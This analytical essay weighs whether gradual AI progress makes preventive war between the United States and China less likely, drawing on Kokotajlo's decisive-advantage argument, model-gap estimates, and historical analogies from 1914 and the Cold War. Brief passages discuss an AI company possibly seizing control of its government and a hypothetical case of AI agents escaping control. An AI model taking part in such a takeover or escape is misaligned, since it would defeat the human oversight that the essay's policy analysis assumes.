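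Faster decisions could help a great deal, for instance in directing drone swarms. But each side in Ukraine has used jamming and netting against the other's drones, and Weisiger expects AGI-controlled weapons to face similar countermeasures. These weapons would also become the enemy's main targets, so an army could use them only as fast as factories replaced them. And a military could get many of the benefits of speed from AI well short of AGI.

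Together these arguments make AI much less frightening to a country with a secure nuclear arsenal. They do not remove every reason for preventive action, because a government that felt safe from invasion might still fear subversion or the loss of Taiwan. It could also try covert sabotage, which is much less likely than a missile strike to provoke nuclear retaliation.

### Burdette and Demelash's four variables

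Burdette and Demelash offer a way to see how much of the danger gradual progress would remove. The later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, uses four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, sets out. (Clark is a cofounder of Anthropic.)

| Variable | What makes a preventive attack more likely |
|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | Leaders expect it to be large, fast and lasting |
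| How well an attack would work | The rival's AI depends on a few vulnerable sites |
| What an attack would cost | Leaders think they can avoid a general war |
| Whether conflict seems inevitable | Leaders expect the rival to attack or make extreme demands once it is stronger |

The risk of conflict is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect these to come quickly and to favor the first country to develop it. If AI instead spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind may think it has time to catch up.

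Gradual progress mainly affects the expected shift in power, and it reduces the risk of conflict in this way only if the shift is slow or small. It may also give countries time to disperse and harden their data centers, which would make an attack less effective. But a rival might then hurry to strike before they finished, as Israeli leaders considered doing when Iran was burying its nuclear plants. Gradual growth in a rival's power also does little to reassure a government that feels sure the rival will eventually attack it.

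Burdette and Demelash worry most about a state that already has a monopoly on AGI, perhaps because it could use its AI to make an attack cheaper and more effective. If several countries develop AI at nearly the same rate, none is likely to have a monopoly for long.

### Smooth progress can still be fast

Fearon's earlier models imply that even a perfectly smooth shift in power can cause war if it is fast enough. Mazarr's conclusion therefore also requires either that AI change the balance of power slowly or that the leading countries stay close in AI capability. Delaney thinks China, for example, is unlikely to lose its power if its AI always remains nearly as good as America's.

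There is good evidence that leads in AI have been short. Arbel and Tokson observe that progress by one developer often helps the others. For example, OpenAI did not publish how it had built o1, but competitors learned from it that a model could be trained to reason at length before answering, and DeepSeek matched o1 four months later.

Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In August, Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) described Chinese models as catching up with their American rivals.

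Future leads might last longer. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking equipment for decades, though they think AI knowledge leaks more easily. Competitors also need access to a model to copy its answers, and the leading American companies now have stronger models that they have not released. A small gap between the United States and China also does not help other countries. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the best models.

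Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a small gap between countries could suddenly widen once one of them automated AI research. That country might reach superintelligence while its rivals still relied on human researchers. They quote Sam Altman of OpenAI on the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year. At that pace, a country that automated its research six months before its rival would do five years' worth of ordinary research in those six months.

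Progress could be continuous and still leave a rival very little time to react if superintelligence followed within months. Hendrycks and Khoja add that governments cannot base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about automated research.

Arbel and Tokson doubt that automated research would create a lasting lead. Technologies usually bring diminishing returns, and AI developers would still need more chips and electricity. A rival could also start to catch up once its own AI began to improve itself. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled, mostly because of AI. That is far below Altman's tenfold speedup, but it makes a large acceleration harder to dismiss.

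Automated research could change the military balance within months if discoveries are the main bottleneck for new weapons, but even five extra years of research would take a long time to matter in war if the bottleneck is building factories, testing weapons and training troops. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a country with superintelligence to field new weapons faster as well as invent them faster, but they do not show that AI would speed up production nearly as much as research. Cyberweapons are a partial exception because they do not need factories. Mazarr's argument is therefore more convincing for submarines and missiles than for cyberattacks.

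### What leaders believe

Mazarr concedes that perceptions will be "at least as important as reality". Mueller thinks stability depends less on the speed of progress toward AGI, or even on what AGI would do, than on what leaders believe about them. Even if a disarming strike is impossible, a government might attack if it thought its rival would soon be capable of one. Weisiger likewise expects military AI to be destabilizing only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about its immediate effects.

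Mazarr thinks neither government currently sees a decisive moment coming. He says most reports find that Chinese experts regard the competition as gradual. These experts think using AI widely matters as much as having the best model, and that freely available Chinese models will win influence abroad.

Other evidence supports this view of China. *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025) disputes that the two countries are racing toward AGI and says that most influential Chinese policy advisers did not expect AGI soon. At a discussion in Davos, the Chinese academic Gong Ke said that the words "AGI" and "chips" appear nowhere in China's main plan for adopting AI (Geopolitechs, *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*). In September 2026, VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* still described Chinese officials as focused on adopting AI throughout the economy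 and keeping it under state control. A Straits Times column that month, *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, said Beijing was more worried about people using AI to tear society apart than about AI destroying humanity.

But Chinese views may be changing. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that the government now considers AGI achievable and necessary. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes Beijing as exploring AGI rather than racing toward it, but says a Chinese vision of AGI is gaining influence among top policymakers.

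*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's main theoretical journal, warned that AI might threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion". It adds that leaders of Chinese AI companies now talk openly about AI that improves itself. The *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down and may not reflect official policy. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have begun to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If so, they do not yet expect the kind of AI that would most alarm a rival.

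American officials seem calm for a different reason. Mazarr says they assume that the United States is ahead and can stay there. They could still expect AI to bring a decisive advantage. The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race" and compared the competition to the space race, which had a clear finish. These officials may become much less calm if they start to expect China to win. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, Stokes advises the government to consider military strikes on Chinese data centers if a surprise breakthrough brings China close to AGI first.

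Mueller recommends that the leading country avoid overselling AGI's military potential while its rival feels insecure. But he notes that the American government has less influence over these expectations than companies that raise them to attract investors. Clark sees a dilemma in Burdette and Demelash's findings, because telling leaders how powerful AI might become could make them more willing to attack. Keeping leaders uninformed would be a poor safeguard, since they would probably find out eventually if AI did become that powerful.

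Mazarr expects leaders to notice that progress is gradual and be reassured. But people often overlook a gradual change for a long time and then revise their views all at once, as many observers of AI did in November when METR published its assessment of Anthropic. A government that did the same could believe it faced a sudden threat even though its rival's AI had improved smoothly.

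## The argument that a decisive advantage can build up unnoticed

Mazarr expects many small advances to leave no country dominant. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2019) started from a similar picture of gradual progress but gave at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would at some point be able to dominate the world.

### A short lead in a fast-moving world

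Kokotajlo took his picture of the future from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He then asked how large a technological lead a country would once have needed to conquer everyone else, and suggested about thirty years.

To explain this, Kokotajlo borrowed the Elo system for rating chess players, in which a lead of 400 points means about a 90% chance of winning. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. Warships changed so quickly in the nineteenth century that a single new ship could roughly match a whole fleet of old ones. No country ever got thirty years ahead of all its rivals, but he thinks one that did could have beaten them.

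If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, thirty years' worth of progress at today's pace would take 0.3 to 3 years. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology today, so an ordinary lead could become decisive if the leader kept it for a few years while progress sped up.

Kokotajlo thought a leading AI company could keep its methods secret from competitors. Leaks and spying depend on people, so he did not expect them to speed up nearly as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. AI companies can also survive for years on investors' money, without selling products that would help competitors copy their methods. Britain failed to keep its early industrial machinery secret, but a company has to guard far less than a whole economy does, and for a much shorter time.

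In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" and keep their discoveries to themselves while still using everyone else's. The leader's advantage shrinks from a year to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of progress in the industrial era. (At 10 to 100 times the speed, six months would be worth only 5 to 50 years, so reaching thirty would take a sixtyfold speedup.)

The thirty-year rule is a rough guess, and Kokotajlo says he is not a historian. The rule also fits badly with Fearon's example of North Korea, which is decades behind the United States in most technologies but has nuclear weapons to protect it.

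### Kokotajlo's retraction

Kokotajlo withdrew the argument in January 2021, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas (how many discoveries the leader has that its rival lacks) with a lead in time (how long the rival needs to reach the leader's present position). Many readers had doubted that a lead would last, but he thought none of them had found this mistake.

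In his model, several projects discover ideas. A project can keep an idea to itself or let everyone use it, and the more ideas a project has access to, the faster it finds new ones.

If every project hoards all its ideas, the leader's stock of ideas grows faster than its rival's, but its lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first.

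Now suppose that the leader discovers only 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from public research. In the analogy, a strong wind pushes both cars and provides 90% of the lead car's acceleration. If the lead car is 30 meters ahead when both are doing 10 meters a second, it leads by three seconds. By the time both cars reach 30 meters a second, the gap might have grown to 33 meters, but the lead car would be only 1.1 seconds ahead.

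The following figures apply this to a leader that starts three years ahead, when progress becomes ten times faster.

| | Lead in time after the speedup | Years of progress at the old speed |
|---|---|---|
| Every project hoards its ideas | 3 years | 30 |
| Projects share nearly all ideas | A little over 0.3 years | A little over 3 |

By Kokotajlo's rule, dominance requires a lead worth about thirty years of progress at the old speed. The speedup makes an ordinary lead decisive if the leader hoards its advances, but leaves the leader barely closer to dominance than before if it shares them. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout the period of faster progress would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

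### What he still defended

Kokotajlo still believed that a short lead could be decisive when technology moves fast enough, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are common. He also thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year transition would probably gain a decisive advantage.

A small extension of his model shows roughly what that would require. Suppose the leader keeps a share *s* of its new ideas private and its rival rediscovers them three years later, while everything else reaches both at once. Once progress settles at its new speed, the leader is 3*s* years ahead. Kokotajlo's share of 30% gives a lead of 0.9 years, which equals thirty years of ordinary progress only if research is at least 33 times faster. A share of 10% gives 0.3 years and requires a hundredfold speedup.

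A commenter on the retraction suggested that a leader could hoard a growing share of ideas if research sped up but spying did not. Kokotajlo agreed that this made a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier periods of rapid change, but he was unsure whether it would outweigh the effect of shared progress.

Christiano's disagreement with Kokotajlo was mainly about companies. He conceded that a major world power could plausibly pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. His concession matters here because states usually take preventive action against other states. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to fight its government, since it might gain control of it through lobbying and activism backed by its technology.

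### How much capability a lead represents

If capability doubles every *d* months, a country that is *L* months ahead has 2^(*L*/*d*) times its rival's capability.

| Lead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 8 months | 2.2 times | 4.7 times |
| 14 months | 4 times | 15 times |

The two doubling times are roughly METR's old and new estimates for AI time horizons. If most progress is shared and faster progress shrinks a six-month lead proportionally, to about 3.1 months, the ratio stays at 1.8 instead of rising to 3.2. Kokotajlo's retraction therefore greatly affects how much a laggard should fear an acceleration.

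These ratios measure the length of tasks that AI can do. An army whose AI can handle tasks 3.2 times as long does not have 3.2 times the striking power. The size of a lead also depends on the scale used to measure it. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best models' scores on an index combining many benchmarks have risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a six-month lead stays at seven points however high the scores get.

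### How the advantage could escape a response

Wildeford and Delaney think the United States might gain a decisive strategic advantage if China failed to understand what was happening. Even if Chinese leaders accepted in theory that superintelligence could be decisive, they would have to be very confident to risk a war over it, and they could still be unsure how soon it would matter militarily.

Delaney puts the chance at about 70% that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence, which leaves a substantial chance that China would not see the danger. Doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence seems more common among influential people in China than in America. If the doubters are wrong, China could be working on other designs when an American company succeeds. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April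 2026 that Chinese policymakers care more about using AI throughout the economy than about reaching AGI. They might therefore regard an American lead in the best models as a commercial problem.

Even a worried government would see only a series of ordinary-looking improvements, and analysts tend to fit each new one into their existing view. However, Delaney points out that slow progress also limits the advantage. Although very fast progress could catch China unprepared, very slow progress might never give the United States a decisive lead. If the transition takes months to years, China probably has time to notice. So with continuous progress, an unnoticed advantage probably requires a serious misjudgment or effective secrecy.

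American companies already keep some of their best models private, but complete silence can be a warning. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb program. Companies that kept selling good models while hiding better ones would probably attract less suspicion than companies that went quiet, as they do in Kokotajlo's scenario.

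### The gap between American and Chinese models

Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones on Epoch AI's index by seven months on average, and by between four and fourteen months overall. Leads in this competition have therefore fallen within the range of 0.3 to 3 years that Kokotajlo assumed was normal. They have not been decisive, but technological progress as a whole has not become ten times faster.

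Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models in 2026 depend heavily on the tests used. In April, CAISI, a center for AI testing within the US standards agency NIST, examined a leading Chinese model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) puts it about eight months behind the best American models. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the gap was only about two months. CAISI's estimate is more convincing because it committed to its tests in advance and some of them were not public.

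CAISI also rated the models on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

Other estimates seem to show near parity. Stanford's annual AI Index put the gap at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, reports that the figure was around 3% by October.

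A small percentage gap between scores can represent many months of progress. Near the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on Epoch AI's index and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145. Qwen3-Max's score was only 6% lower, but at a rate of 14 points a year, that gap amounts to more than seven months of progress.

The Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much a ranking can change with the test. When it came out in October, it scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). The firm then revised the index to include more realistic software engineering, harder reasoning and more private tests. Kimi fell from fourth on the old version to twelfth on the new one, with 47 points against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 (祁, 2026, *美国大模型为何再度领先*). 祁, an AI entrepreneur, thinks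 the new tests may have exposed a gap that the old ones missed, and that AI-driven AI research may be starting to widen it.

The gap is particularly large in hacking, where a lead could become a military advantage without any new factories. In July, British and American government testers published an assessment of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

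Together, these results suggest that the best public Chinese models are perhaps four to eight months behind overall, and further behind in cyberattacks. The evidence from late 2026 is too mixed to show whether the gap is growing.

### Theft and imitation

A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it has learned, and a thief can copy these like any other files. Wildeford and Delaney judged in 2025 that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A theft could close most of the gap in a day. But Delaney notes that China might lack the computing power to compete even with the same models. The thief would also start falling behind again as soon as the leader improved its model.

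Rivals can copy some of a model's skills without stealing it by training their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents on the practice. In one case, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model.

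An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people who know how Chinese developers work disagreed, and also credited better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

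Imitation can still be quick. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of an American proprietary model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

American companies and officials are trying to slow this down. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that better safeguards against distillation have helped delay the next flagship model from the Chinese company Z.AI. A US rule that took effect on November 19 also restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centers. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

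Longer intervals between releases would make the gap vary more. If a developer is six months behind on the day it releases a model and releases every six months, it will be twelve months behind just before its next release. If it releases once a year, it will be eighteen months behind by then. Other Chinese companies may release models in between, so the national gap would vary less.

In Kokotajlo's analogy, these measures weaken the wind that pushes both cars. If they work, the American lead, measured in time, will shrink less when research speeds up, and the capability gap will grow. China would be very unlikely to miss the cause, since the chip rule is public and its own companies can tell when their models fall behind.

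A lead needs very good security to stay hidden. Spies who can steal a model can probably also find out how capable it is, so security weak enough to let a rival catch up would also let it learn of the danger. American companies would have to keep those spies out to maintain a large, unnoticed lead, and Wildeford and Delaney doubted in 2025 that they could.

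## The argument that tension rises until war

A government that thinks a rival could gain a decisive advantage unnoticed has to stay on guard constantly. If both sides had the same trigger in mind, they could relax until it came near. When AI progress is continuous, any month might be the last in which an attack would still work, so each side must keep asking whether it has already waited too long. Some strategists think this makes war more likely eventually, even if no particular month looks dangerous.

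### The hair trigger

Rehman and colleagues raised this worry about MAIM. They expected each side to watch the other's AI work "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr, who helped write that warning, also thinks gradual progress will calm leaders. The two views are compatible because the warning is about governments that have threatened to attack if a rival goes too far. He considers threats of war over ambiguous conditions profoundly destabilizing.

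Constant watching produces false alarms. Suppose a government reviews the evidence every month and has a 1% chance each time of wrongly concluding that its rival is about to become unbeatable. Over ten years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 70%. If one alarm in ten led to an attack, the chance of a mistaken attack would be about 11%, or 21% with two governments watching each other.

Schelling described a related danger in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A householder with a gun goes downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

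The householder's problem depends on the advantage of shooting first. Nuclear missiles can create the same problem, since a country cannot fire missiles that a first strike has destroyed. But a country that lost its data centers would still have its missiles and could retaliate almost as well as before. Fear of losing data centers is therefore probably a weaker reason to strike first than fear of losing vulnerable missiles, unless leaders think a rival's AI is about to disarm them.

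### How a small risk adds up

Even if tension never rises, a small risk becomes large when it lasts long enough. If the chance of war is *p* in every year, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A yearly risk of 2% comes to about 18% over ten years. The 2% is only an illustration, since nobody has a reliable estimate of the yearly risk. The total depends heavily on whether the risk grows or shrinks.

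| Yearly risk of war | Chance of war within 10 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Starts at 2% and falls by a fifth each year | 9% | 10% |
| Starts at 2% and rises by a tenth each year | 28% | 97% |

In the second case, the rivals could coexist indefinitely with about a 90% chance of avoiding war. They might do this by learning to interpret each other's behavior or by protecting their weapons. The argument that tension rises until war assumes something closer to the third case.

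### Kreps's case for speed

One way to reduce the total is to shorten the dangerous period, as the political scientist Sarah Kreps recommends in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. She thinks the long, ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival. She builds on Robert Jervis's point that the security dilemma is worse when states cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones. AI adds to the uncertainty because much of the progress is in data, private code and computing clusters, which outsiders cannot count the way they count missiles. Companies also lead much of the work and may take steps that their governments did not intend.

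Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, although systems with some of its abilities may come sooner. She also assumes moderate transparency, in which governments and competing companies can see benchmark results, the scale of training and similar signs of progress, but developers keep their designs and data private. She argues that under these conditions, faster and more open development would leave less time for miscalculation and give rivals similar expectations.

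Kreps expects AGI to help keep the peace once it exists. It could simulate the effects of a blockade or economic sanctions and show leaders consequences they had overlooked. Each country would have its own simulator, but countries could share methods for testing them. Rivals might then at least agree on the likely results of a given move. Kreps acknowledges that AI makes mistakes and that governments could rely on it too much, so she wants militaries to test these systems early and plan for errors.

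Kreps's timeline already looks too long given the pace METR has measured, and if AGI is only a few years away, acceleration would shorten the wait by much less. Faster progress has not brought openness either. As Anthropic's progress accelerated, the company kept its strongest models private and withheld much of the evidence that would have helped outsiders judge its pace. Most of the benefits Kreps describes come from transparency, which governments could pursue without speeding up AI development.

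Better information also addresses only one of Fearon's causes of war. It can correct a government's overestimate of its own army. But a state that correctly foresees its decline faces a commitment problem, and a good simulator might only make that decline clearer.

### Brundage's case against it

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in the same volume that the speed of AI progress is itself the danger. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Competition at that pace tempts developers to cut corners. When he wrote in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stated in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if other developers did. Companies had sometimes held models back for many months, but by then they typically gave outside testers days or weeks.

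Brundage describes two ways in which this could lead to war between states. In a flash war, automated military systems react to each other so quickly that the fighting escalates before people understand it. He compares this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when stock prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Alternatively, a state might attack because it believed a rival would soon be able to neutralize its nuclear weapons. If leaders thought they had only weeks to act, they might attack on incomplete evidence.

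The United States and the Soviet Union had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to set up regular contacts between their armed forces. Brundage doubts that AI will allow as much time, because it could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months.

Faster development shortens the dangerous period but may raise the risk in each year. Cutting the wait from ten years to three would reduce the total risk only if the yearly risk rose less than about threefold, since ten years at 2% carry the same total risk as three years at about 6.5%. Nobody can measure how much the yearly risk would rise, but Fearon's bargaining model gives a reason to expect an increase, because a faster shift in power gives the declining state more reason to attack. Brundage's argument is stronger unless acceleration also makes AI development much more open.

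### The beliefs that justify a race

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence before its rivals. People who make this argument assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand the stakes. Katzke and Futerman, who do not defend these assumptions, point out that a rival that shares them should see the American project as a threat to its survival. The rival might then attack before the project was finished, perhaps with hackers or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited.

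They think the United States could race without a significant risk of war in only three situations. The rival might not understand how important superintelligence is, but that contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. The United States might keep the project secret, but it would probably be too large to hide. Or the rival might expect to win, in which case the race is close and the United States may lose.

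Peace that depends on a close race is fragile. A rival that expects to win has a reason to wait, but it loses that reason when it falls too far behind. If both sides advance smoothly, neither can be sure when the gap has grown that large, and the leader may not notice that its rival has given up on winning.

Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would bring an extremely rapid or sudden leap in military power. They expect other states would keep up if the gains were gradual. Their argument therefore applies to fast continuous progress but not to slow progress, unless leaders wrongly expect a leap.

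Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma. Each state prefers mutual restraint to a race and will race only if it expects the other to, much like the armies in Goldstein's game of limited and total war. Inspections could therefore end the race by showing each side that the other was holding back. They think inspections would be feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. This seems too optimistic, since today's most advanced models come from companies that also sell AI to the public.

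### When uncertainty restrains and when it doesn't

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* classifies how states might respond if a rival seemed about to win the AGI race, or if they had won it themselves and faced challengers. It concentrates on preventive action and draws on past power shifts and the spread of nuclear weapons. The paper concludes that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to act especially strong. That uncertainty could also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they do not know how large or near the danger is.

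Which of these happens probably depends on whether leaders expect another chance to act. A government that can attack next year with about the same risks and losses has good reason to wait for better evidence. If it thinks this is its last chance, waiting could mean giving up the attack. In 2007, Israel saw the approaching start-up of Syria's reactor as such a deadline, but the United States did not.

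The same uncertainty could therefore restrain a government for years and then push it toward war once it began to fear that it would soon lose its chance to act. If so, several years of restraint would be weak evidence of how it would behave later.

### Europe before 1914

The years before the First World War are the best historical example of rising tension. The great powers quarreled over Morocco in 1905 and 1911, over Bosnia in 1908, over the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913, and over a German general's command in Constantinople in the winter of 1913. Each time they avoided a general war, but the crisis of July 1914 led to one.

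This sequence does not prove that tension was rising. If each of the six crises had the same 15% chance of causing a general war, there would be a 62% chance that at least one of them did.

Some crises did make later compromise harder. Russia gave way to German pressure over Bosnia in 1909, and its leaders were determined not to be humiliated again. In October 1913 Serbia obeyed an Austrian ultimatum to withdraw from Albania, which encouraged Austrian leaders to think threats worked. But Britain and Germany cooperated during the Balkan Wars, and their relations were better in early 1914 than three years earlier.

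The gradual growth of Russian power also led military leaders to call repeatedly for preventive war. Helmuth von Moltke, the head of the German general staff, told the Kaiser in December 1912 that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". His Austrian counterpart, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, urged war against Serbia about 25 times in 1913. Neither general's country went to war until the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914 provided an occasion. Historians still disagree about how much the fear of Russia influenced the decisions that followed, but in this case the shift in power was gradual and an unrelated event still determined when the war began.

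The pressure to act immediately arose only in the last week before the war. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could fully mobilize, so once Russia began to call up its army on July 30, 1914, German generals thought every day of delay would hurt them. Germany declared war on Russia two days later. AI rivals do not yet depend on anything as rigid as those mobilization schedules, though automated weapons could leave them even less time to decide.

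### The Cold War

The Cold War was also long and tense, but it ended without a direct war between the superpowers. The American nuclear monopoly lasted only about four years, according to Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, US Navy Secretary Francis Matthews suggested in a public speech starting a war to compel cooperation for peace. The Truman administration disowned the speech.

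Kreps attributes the repeated crises between 1945 and 1962 to deep uncertainty about the other side. The most dangerous of them, the Cuban missile crisis, does not fit this explanation well, because it came after the balance of power had become clearer. Satellite photographs had shown the weakness of the Soviet missile force by late 1961, and in October of that year a senior Pentagon official announced that the United States was well ahead. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for that weakness.

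The Soviet Union then went from a handful of long-range missiles to rough equality with the United States by about 1970. The shift was large and fairly steady, but the United States did not attack. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider nuclear deterrence central to the absence of total war. Deterrence explains the later calm better than greater certainty does.

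One peaceful ending is not strong evidence that the danger was small. With a 2% risk of war each year, a rivalry would last 45 years without war about 40% of the time. Even with a 5% risk, it would last that long about 10% of the time. President Kennedy put the odds of war in the Cuban missile crisis alone at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen.

The United States and China resemble the Cold War rivals more than the powers of 1914, because both could expect terrible damage from a nuclear war. That makes tension less likely to rise steadily until it leads to war. But the comparison would be much less reassuring if either government began to believe that AI could take away its ability to retaliate.

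### Making it safer to wait

A leading country could try to convince its rivals that they would be safe even if it won the race. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that the United States could do this by making public promises, training its AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty, and giving Congress more say over first strikes. A promise of restraint would apply at every level of AI capability, so the two sides would not have to agree on a threshold. But new rules for AI-derived weapons might alarm a rival by suggesting that such weapons were on the way.

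A rival might also doubt that the promise would last. A penalty that matters to the United States now could become trivial if AI made it far richer and stronger. American intentions could change too, either under new leaders or because domination had become easy. Suppose the rival trusts the present government but sees a probability *p* that it will turn aggressive later. If a preventive war would cost the rival *c* and domination would cost it *V*, it will hold back only if

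*p* ≤ *c*/*V*.

If war would cost 20 and domination 100, the rival will tolerate at most a 20% chance of betrayal.

Simply spending money to appear peaceful would not help, because an aggressive government has even more to gain from avoiding an early attack and would spend just as much. *Demonstrating Restraint* explores putting American AI chips in another country. American developers could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The paper acknowledges that this arrangement is far outside normal national security policy, and that a dominant United States might be able to take the chips back by force.

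Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy relies less on trust. It draws on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry, and it would make American AI resilient enough to survive an attack. A government confident of surviving has less reason to search for the last safe moment to strike first. But the plan is for the United States, and peace also depends on China feeling secure. If American countermeasures weakened China's forces while China's AI remained vulnerable, Chinese leaders might feel more pressure to act. The United States would probably have to accept similar protections in China, including some that made Chinese AI harder to sabotage.

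Shared measurement could make false alarms less common. Kreps suggests tracking computing power and energy use, and Brundage proposes that countries do joint safety research, visit each other's laboratories and give advance notice of major new models. He wants them to agree on such measures before a crisis, whereas Washington and Moscow set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis. But the more open country may put itself at a disadvantage if the other hides its work. Kreps therefore expects transparency to grow in small, verifiable steps.

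Accurate measurements can also cause alarm, as they may have done in Moscow in 1961. Sharing evidence about dangers that both sides face might work better than sharing capability scores. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), from RAND, models the race as a game in which states decide whether to accelerate by weighing the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks. The last of several versions of the game adds accumulating risks, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous AI, which could create conditions for cooperation. For example, if one country reported that its AI agents had escaped control, both countries might see a reason to slow down, though the other might also see a reason to shut the program down by force.
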